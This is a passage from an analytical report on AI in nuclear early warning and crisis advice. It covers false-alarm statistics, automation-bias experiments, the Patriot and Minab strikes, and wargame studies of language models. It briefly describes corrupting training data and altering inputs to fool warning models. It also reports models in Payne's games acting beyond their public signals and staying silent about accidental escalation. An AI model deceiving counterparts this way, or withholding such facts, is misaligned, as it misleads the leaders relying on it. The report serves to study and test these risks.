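Better detection hardly changes this result. Even if the system caught every attack, the crisis figure would still be about 50 percent. A government can use a developer's advertised detection rate to judge how likely it is to be warned of an attack, but the rate is very little help in deciding whether to believe a warning.

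The premature-reliance scenario can result from a mistake about the system's false-alarm rate. Suppose leaders in a severe crisis believe that their new AI system gives false alarms on 1 day in 100,000, when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. If an alarm sounds, they will be 99 percent sure of an attack when the actual probability is about 50 percent. In calm times the same mistake would do less harm, because even at the lower rate most alarms would be false and leaders would have reason to wait.

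Operating the system would not quickly reveal the mistake. A system with the worse rate has about a one-in-three chance of running for three years without a false alarm. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no worse than 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 consecutive days, or about 820 years, without a false alarm. Replaying old sensor recordings would be much faster, but it would test the system only under conditions that someone has already recorded.

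### When two sensors share one model

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each give a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day once in a million days on average, or about once every 2,700 years.

Now suppose that one AI model combines the data from both networks, and that on 1 day in 10,000 it wrongly shows an attack on both. Although the model is ten times more reliable than either network, false joint alarms would now come roughly once in 27 years, about a hundred times more often than before, because the model's errors are far more common than coincidental false alarms from both networks. If each network independently detects 99 percent of attacks, a joint alarm in a calm period would be real about half the time without the model,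 but only about 1 percent of the time with it. Officers who still think of the two networks as independent would badly overestimate the chance that a joint alarm is real.

Two separate models trained on the same simulated attacks may also make the same mistake. The matching Oko satellites illustrate that agreement between similar systems is weak confirmation.

The US Space Force is already combining more of its warning data. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes a new ground system, FORGE, meant to fuse data from old and new satellites and ground sensors and distribute the results quickly. In September 2025, Space Operations Command accepted into service a part of FORGE that processes missile-warning data. A system can fuse data without using a learning model or hiding the separate readings, but a tester should check whether it does either.

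### Why maturity is hard to prove

No country has been attacked with nuclear missiles, so developers have no recordings of such an attack. Missile tests and conventional wars provide data on real launches, but not on hundreds of missiles launched at once while an enemy attacks the sensors. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that there is little data from nuclear crises of any kind, and that peacetime data may be a poor guide to them. A model could therefore score well for years and still be wrong in a crisis, when its owner needs it.

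Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but these reflect what their designers think an attack would look like. A learning system may pick up quirks of the simulator that a real attack would not share. The 1979 alarm also showed that a simulation can be realistic enough to fool people for a time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum *False Events* (1980) recorded that in March 1980, during tests of a radar not yet in service, one simulated target was "mis-correlated" with a real one.

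Warning systems can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers had chosen Oko's viewing angle to avoid glare, but on one night that angle helped produce glare, and a bright cloud resembled a missile. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls such systems brittle because they cannot react to events in their wider context as people can. A model's confidence score may not help, because unless testers have checked it in comparable conditions, a high score may mean only that the input resembles something in the training data.

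An adversary can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose by altering inputs or corrupting training data, the methods that worried the Subversionists at RAND's workshops. Horowitz and colleagues add that altered inputs can lead a neural network to misidentify false data with high confidence. They wrote in 2019 that extra training could reduce this weakness but that no known method removed it. AI has become far more capable since then, but good average performance is still weak evidence of how a system will behave when an opponent chooses the inputs.

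An attacker would most want to hide a real launch, while a third party hoping to start a war might want to fake one. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether controllers who were so good at dismissing stray data could have recognized a real attack that followed it.

### How AI could make false alarms rarer

The case for AI in early warning starts with operators' workload. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Operators must examine and dismiss these false alarms, which do not reach the president. More sensitive sensors add to the workload because they pick up more things that aren't missiles. The main scanning sensor on the current satellites is three times as sensitive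 as its predecessor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*.

The Space Force responded with a machine-learning filter from Northrop Grumman that weighs dozens of features of each track. In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, the filter removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real events. At the current rate, that would leave operators with about 1,300 false tracks a month, or roughly 240 for every real event.

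This is good evidence that the filter can reduce work, but weaker evidence that it would never miss a missile. Sodders does not say how many events in the study were real. If real events were as rare as in daily operations, there were only about 80, and a filter that missed as many as 3.5 percent of real missiles could plausibly have passed the test. The sample may have included far more real events, and a tester would need to know how many.

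What the filter does with a doubtful track also matters. Sodders describes it as reducing the false events that operators see. A Northrop Grumman director quoted in C4ISRNET's *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) said instead that the software would present a doubtful track to an operator, who would decide. Someone can find the filter's mistakes if it labels doubtful tracks, but not if it removes those tracks. The developers planned to have the filter in use in 2025, and Reim reported the same schedule in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*.

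The satellites of 1980 already compared heat sources with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. A learning system could use more features at once and separate missiles from fires or sunlight more reliably. But its developers would have to keep adding new foreign missiles to the training data, as the Northrop Grumman director acknowledged, and an enemy might save an unfamiliar missile for a real attack.

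Software that looks for faulty equipment may be the safest of these uses, since its output is a reason to doubt an alarm. In June 1980 it would have flagged missile counts that jumped at random and displays that disagreed. But where an ordinary check is enough, a learning model only adds another thing to test. NORAD solved the 1980 problem by simpler means, adding programs that checked each outgoing message against its input and changing the test message so that it no longer looked like a warning.

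All of this could give leaders more time, which Messmer counts among AI's possible benefits, as do Horowitz and colleagues. In Blair's timeline, warning teams have about three minutes between the first satellite detection and their report, so instant analysis could save at most three minutes there, and perhaps a little more in preparing the president's briefing. Software cannot bring the missiles into the radars' view any sooner. The larger benefit would come from alarms that operators rule out in the first few minutes, because those would never reach the president.

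### Where the saved minutes go

Leaders may use extra warning time to act sooner instead of checking longer. Earlier improvements in warning had partly this effect. According to the National Security Archive, the first long-range warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, which made it possible in principle to launch on warning, and satellites made the option more robust in the early 1970s. A 1975 RAND report, later published by the Archive, found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. With 25 to 30 minutes of warning, it became practical to plan to fire them before Soviet warheads landed. Blair argued that once this option was part of war planning, it weakened older safeguards such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress.

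Longer warning has also allowed people to wait. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that in 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told that about 250 missiles were coming and waited for confirmation before calling Carter. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before he meant to wake the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The story is secondhand, but it shows how waiting a few minutes can reveal a false alarm.

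The objection weakens the claim that faster analysis is stabilizing in itself. It applies less to filters and fault detectors, which can prevent false alarms however quickly leaders act. But a government that gets fewer false alarms may trust its warning system more and become readier to launch on a warning. Officials' rules, set beforehand, determine whether the minutes saved are used for checking. For example, a rule could forbid recommending a launch to the president before radar has confirmed the attack. The drawback is that, on Blair's timeline, radar may not confirm it until minute 15.

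### What a tester should demand

GAO's review of the Cold War alarms is a useful precedent. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable, but also warned that no system can cover every exception. A government should not rely on an AI warning system until its testers have obtained the following:

1. **An upper limit on the false-alarm rate.** An average is not enough. The developer should state how bad the rate could be given the amount of testing, and leaders should use that figure when they judge an alarm. Crisis conditions need their own figure.
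2. **A count of the real launches it missed,** along with the number in the test. Until that number is large, a filter should label doubtful tracks and leave them on the screen.
3. **Trials on conditions left out of training,** such as new missile types, unusual sun angles, damaged sensors and many launches at once.
4. **Attempts to deceive it** by a team that does not answer to the developer, and a record of where the training data came from and who could have altered it.
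5. **A direct path to each sensor's own readings.** Testers should make the fusion model fail during exercises and see whether officers notice, since automation bias may lead them to accept its output. The Pentagon's 2026 request for missile-threat software asks for the origin of data, which would help, but a label on a fused picture is no substitute for a separate display.
6. **A test site cut off from the live system.** NORAD built one in Colorado Springs after test data caused the 1979 alarm. New software can also run beside the old system for a long period, with its results hidden from the officers on duty.
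7. **New tests after every significant update.** Years without a false alarm count as evidence for the version that ran during those years. After retraining, the model may behave differently on exactly the rare inputs that matter most.

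## Testing whether operators trust the machine too much or too little

An AI system's warnings reach a president through people, so what matters is the combined error rate of the people and the machine. Suppose an old warning system raises ten false alarms in ten years and officers dismiss nine of them, so one gets through. A new AI system raises only four in the same period, but officers trust it more and dismiss half, so two get through. In this invented example, leaders receive twice as many false warnings from the new system, even though it raises fewer false alarms. To match the old result, officers would have to dismiss three of the four.

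Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks of military AI come more from how people use it, and sometimes over-rely on it, than from the technology itself. That probably goes too far, since a bad sensor or model can mislead a careful officer. But the paper identifies a risk that tests of the software alone will miss.

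Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgment should override it. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses something because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, when a person follows incorrect output. Researchers call the opposite tendency, rejecting the output of a reliable machine, algorithm aversion.

| Error | Example in early warning |
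|---|---|
| **Omission** | A filter removes a real missile from the screen, and the operator does not look at the raw data |
| **Commission** | A model shows an attack, and the officer reports it although the radars show nothing |
| **Algorithm aversion** | Software correctly traces an alarm to sunlight on clouds, and the officer reports an attack anyway |

A person makes the decision in all three cases, so requiring a human in the loop does not prevent any of them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode the user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

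### Horowitz's three stages

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that trust in a new technology and its actual performance often move out of step. His model has three stages:

1. **Overconfidence.** People expect more of the technology than it can do. This may do little harm if the armed forces never field it. If they do, automation bias sets in, and operators look less hard for errors. Horowitz considers this the most dangerous stage for strategic stability. Officers might rely on a warning algorithm that had too little data to learn from, and leaders who believe AI gives them superior surveillance might take more chances in a crisis.
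2. **Trust gap.** Accidents and disappointments lower expectations while the technology keeps improving, so people now trust it less than they should. Horowitz compares this to the US Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better designs that were already mature. The nuclear danger is that officers ignore, or never receive, software that would have exposed a false warning.
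3. **Calibration.** With knowledge and experience, people's expectations come to match the system's performance. Both kinds of mistake become less likely, though a calibrated officer can still be unlucky.

Horowitz presents this as a conceptual model and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. An early accident can also turn an organization against a technology altogether.

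Calibration may not last once people reach it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) suggested that a mature technology produces a new and more stable overconfidence. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Early-warning officers might work for years without seeing their system fail, and could lose the habit of checking it as a result.

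Horowitz thinks a small trust gap, meaning slightly too little trust in the machine, could be useful in detecting missile attacks as a hedge against automation bias. Petrov, for example, doubted a warning to which his console gave the highest reliability rating. This distrust helps when the machine reports an attack, because an officer who doubts the report will look for confirmation. But if the machine correctly reports that an alarm is false, a distrustful officer may keep treating the alarm as real. Even when doubt is useful, checking takes minutes that a government planning to launch under attack may feel it can't spare.

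### Students and pilots with an imperfect aid

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the classic experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

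The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), although correct readings were on the screen.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 percent of all events, compared with 84 percent for students without it. They did better on the many events the aid handled correctly and much worse on the few it got wrong. An air force might welcome this trade-off in routine monitoring, but in nuclear warning the rare failures matter most.

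The students estimated that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, but it actually announced 94 percent. By the usual definition of calibration, they trusted it slightly too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. An assessor should therefore record what officers do when the machine is wrong, because their stated opinion of it may be a poor guide to their behavior.

Professional pilots have more at stake than students playing a simulator, but they made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, though they said afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

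### The public and the West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether knowing more about AI protects people from automation bias. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the person then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

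People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that more knowledge corrects this.

The differences are modest, and some of the advice was right, so the accuracy of the changed answers is more informative than the number of changes. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

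The experiment supports the idea that experience improves calibration, but it doesn't confirm the order of Horowitz's stages. The people who knew least tended toward distrust, whereas his model starts with overconfidence. The experiment also compares different people at one time, while his model describes a technology over many years.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent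 for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

This is encouraging evidence that over-reliance is not inevitable in a military setting. Kahn and colleagues had thought the opposite result plausible, because officers work under time pressure, know their own limits and often lack technical training in AI. But the experiment does not show that West Point's teaching caused the difference, because the cadets also differed from the public in other ways and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

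The evidence on distrust is harder to interpret. Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, which Kahn and colleagues classify as algorithm aversion. However, the number of rounds they count is close to the total in which anyone received AI advice. The figure therefore probably includes many people who had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

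The cadets also changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they heard that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but it could mislead a warning officer, because a system can pass extensive tests without ever having faced conditions like those of a real attack.

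None of the participants faced a nuclear warning, and the aircraft tests could not measure errors of omission. The experiments show that over-reliance is common and that its extent varies with the user, but nobody can apply their percentages to a missile-warning crew.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the incidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They also describe human failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Horowitz cites the case as an example of automation bias because crews had false confidence in the machine's identification.

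The Patriot case applies fairly well to nuclear warning. A Patriot crew has very little time, the software has already classified the object, and the crew may have no other source to check. The organization's habits mattered as well as the individual's judgment, so a more skeptical operator might not have been enough. The main difference is that a Patriot battery can fire on its own crew's decision, whereas a nuclear warning passes through several command posts and then to the president. Those extra steps help only if the people at each one look at separate evidence instead of repeating the first assessment.

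In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes made the opposite error and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Simply teaching crews to distrust their machines would make this mistake more likely.

### The strike on a school in Minab

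On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Agahi puts the toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably caused by faulty intelligence on the target. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but satellite images show a wall separating it from the base since 2015.

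US forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, images, communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and drafted attack plans.

Press accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the error:

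- **People with old information.** In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. It pointed out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images.
- **A lost note.** An analyst had recorded that the site was a school, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to The Decoder.
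- **Over-reliance on AI.** In September Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. They blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline of that partisan newsletter goes further than the findings it relays, in which AI is one of four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

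Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

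Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) found that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike by November 26. An outside general submitted a first version of the report in April, and US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, has held it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

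The press accounts are compatible. People may have failed to update a record, Maven may have passed it on, and officers working quickly may have accepted it. Whether this was automation bias depends on whether those officers could have seen the analyst's note or a current image and did not look. No public source establishes this. If they had only the old record, even a well-calibrated officer might have approved the strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. He may be right, but that would not rule out over-reliance, because a person also makes the final decision in every error of commission.

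Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures don't settle the question, because the software may have improved since then and the reported failure at Minab concerned what a building was used for, which is a different problem from recognizing a vehicle in an image.

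Agahi uses the Minab strike to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments in nuclear early warning. The strike is most directly relevant to nuclear targeting, where old records and images can also lead planners to the wrong building, and to conventional strikes that hit something a nuclear-armed rival values. It is less directly relevant to missile warning, which depends on live sensors. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, Minab is better evidence of what happens when fast software uses outdated data than of how readily officers defer to AI.

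### Whether military caution is enough

Horowitz also gives reasons not to be alarmed. Modern armed forces test their systems strictly, and difficulty in validating AI has been a major obstacle to its adoption in the US military. Commanders want weapons that work and stay under their control, so they have good reason to train warning crews against automation bias. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. People also make deadly mistakes without machines, especially when tired or angry.

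This is a good reason to doubt that a confident nuclear power will hand launch decisions to software, but a weaker reason to expect good judgment from people who use software as an adviser. Strict testing keeps bad systems out, but passing gives a system a reputation that encourages people to stop checking it. The Patriot belonged to a well-funded military with strong reasons to protect its own aircraft. Kahn and colleagues add that an organization might instruct personnel, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such procedures would show no personal bias, so an experiment on individuals would not detect the problem.

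Caution can also weaken over time. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, hired about 166 people for the work and gave instructions to use AI tools to lower the risk. If the officials Bloomberg cited are right that staffing cuts contributed to Minab, a military that had prepared for this kind of mistake made it anyway. An assessor should therefore ask which checks are in force now and how many people carry them out. Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take more risks, so the argument from caution also applies less well to them.

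### What training, displays and drills can fix

In a second experiment, Skitka's group tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids and how this leads to errors. They still followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions (43 percent), compared with 3.84 for students who had the usual training. Learning about over-reliance had no effect on errors of omission.

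The more obvious remedies did not work. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen message. A second crew member did not help either, although the experimenters had also given that person arithmetic to do. Warning centers that count on colleagues to catch mistakes should test whether they do.

Display design may help more than reminders. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs lead people to check the machine's output independently, whereas simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A warning display could, for example, ask an officer to judge the satellite and radar readings before it shows the AI's estimate. This is a reasonable inference from the research, but nobody has publicly tested it on nuclear warning crews. Judging the readings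 first would also take some of the roughly three minutes US warning teams have to make their first report.

Drills with planted errors can measure how people and machine perform together. A crew would face simulated alarms, some of them false, without knowing which. The crew's rate of catching errors can be tested quickly, whereas the machine's false-alarm rate might take centuries to establish. If crews dismiss 29 planted false alarms in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident that they dismiss at least 90 percent of alarms like those. The drills must also include simulated real attacks, because otherwise a crew that dismissed everything would get a perfect score. They should include events that the AI fails to report, too, since those are the errors that training has not reduced.

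Planting errors regularly might also keep crews alert, as Lyell and Coiera's finding about aids of varying accuracy suggests. But planting too many could create a trust gap. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system more after seeing it fail. Instructors should therefore reveal the planted errors afterwards and tell crews how often the real system is known to fail. They should also run the drills on separate equipment, so that officers do not mistake a real warning for a drill.

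Even good drills have limits. Instructors can plant only errors they have thought of, and officers know that no cities are at stake in an exercise. Training also cannot give officers evidence that the system does not provide, such as a current image or the separate sensor readings.

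## Testing AI advice in simulated nuclear crises

A warning system shows only whether missiles are on their way. Leaders in a crisis must also judge what a rival wants, how it will react and what to do next. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write plausible answers to all three questions. Even a model with no connection to any weapon could influence a president by forecasting the rival's response, drafting the options, or summarizing reports, which affects what the president reads first.

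Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Those promises still allow an AI model to advise the people who decide.

*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) argues for using models as forecasters. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, imagines planners asking a model how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. In his invented answer, the model puts the chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan at 68 percent, no response at 20 percent, a nuclear strike on Guam at 10 percent and one on Hawaii at 2 percent. He would treat this forecast as one input among several.

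A planner would read that answer as a 12 percent chance of nuclear war, but there is no record of similar attacks on China to check the number against. Automation bias could lead the planner to give it more weight than it deserves. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn more generally in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and flood them with information in a crisis.

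Researchers have tested what models recommend by placing them in simulated crises. They say that a model "chooses" an action when its written answer names that action, without implying that the model has beliefs or intentions.

### The 2024 experiments

Most later work responds to an experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to a summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), every model escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers.

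In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to give the team's moves. The two larger studies published in 2026 have no human comparison group, so they can show how models differ from one another but not whether officials would have done better.

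### Payne's 21 games

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published a more elaborate test in February 2026, in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

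Each model went through three steps on every turn:

1. **Reflect.** It assessed the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge both.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next move and said how confident it was.
3. **Decide.** It issued a public signal of what it intended and chose a private action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. Each chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game.

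Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even a threat, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended.

The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. A game against itself counts as two appearances.

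| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The best-known figure from the study, which Peters repeats, is that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the simulated conflicts. This refers to the 20 of 21 games in which at least one side carried out a tactical nuclear strike.

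Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of one game. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical strikes, and the accident rule escalated each to strategic war. Payne's totals for strategic war include these accidents, so his totals for tactical use probably include accidents too, some of which could have turned a threat into a strike.

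The sample is also small. If Claude's true rate of strategic war were almost one game in five, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 14 games.

### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2 won more often and used tactical nuclear weapons more often when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it lost all four matches against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight and used tactical weapons in all eight. Part of its written reasoning in one of those games was that it was behind and had no later turn in which to recover.

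Claude, by contrast, won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six games with deadlines. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier empty threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won.

Payne suggests that safety training gives a model a high threshold for escalation but does not prevent it from escalating under enough pressure. The change in GPT-5.2 is too large to be explained by chance, but the deadline may not have caused all of it, because the scenarios with deadlines also described worse emergencies. In one, players read that whoever hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action." Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories around them. He mentions early rounds of this same scenario,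 without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. That supports his explanation, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts raised the possibility. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the common human error of explaining other people's behavior by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

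Opponents were often reasonable to read an escalation as deliberate, at least against Claude. Claude went beyond its public signal in 60 to 70 percent of its mid- and high-level actions, far more often than accidents could explain. GPT-5.2 exceeded its signals only about 10 percent of the time, so an accident was a more plausible explanation when it did. It is more worrying that the side that had the accident stayed silent about it. A government whose forces had fired by mistake could tell its rival so, and an adviser that never suggested this would have left out one of the easiest ways to stop a war.

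The models also never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Their mildest action, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7 percent of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, but his scoring rule may partly explain it, because a side that made concessions while its opponent pressed forward lost territory.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

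Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked models for advice instead of having them play. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping another state from acquiring them. The team varied the countries in the scenarios and added sentences that changed the framing, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

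In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. In the arms control scenarios, it could only advise the state to cooperate with an agreement or not to cooperate.

| Model | Nuclear threat or use | Nuclear use alone | Escalation prompts on which all five runs agreed | Advised against arms-control cooperation |
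|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 0.8% | 25% | 53% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 1.9% | 72% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 0.7% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5% | 0.9% | 37% | 52% |

Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Jensen and colleagues see this as consistent with the taboo on nuclear use, but they worry that advisers that suggest threats so readily could help normalize them. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a ranking of which models are fit to advise on nuclear decisions.

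The models were often inconsistent. Across all eight, the five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model suggests a nuclear threat in 20 percent of its answers to a question, and five officers each ask it once, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will receive that advice. That officer may not know that most of the others probably did not. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

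The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. GLM's rate was 55 percent for North Korea and 13 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited. But if planners used one of these models to forecast an opponent's behavior, it would choose nuclear options more often when playing North Korea than when playing China, and the planners could not tell from the benchmark whether the difference was realistic.

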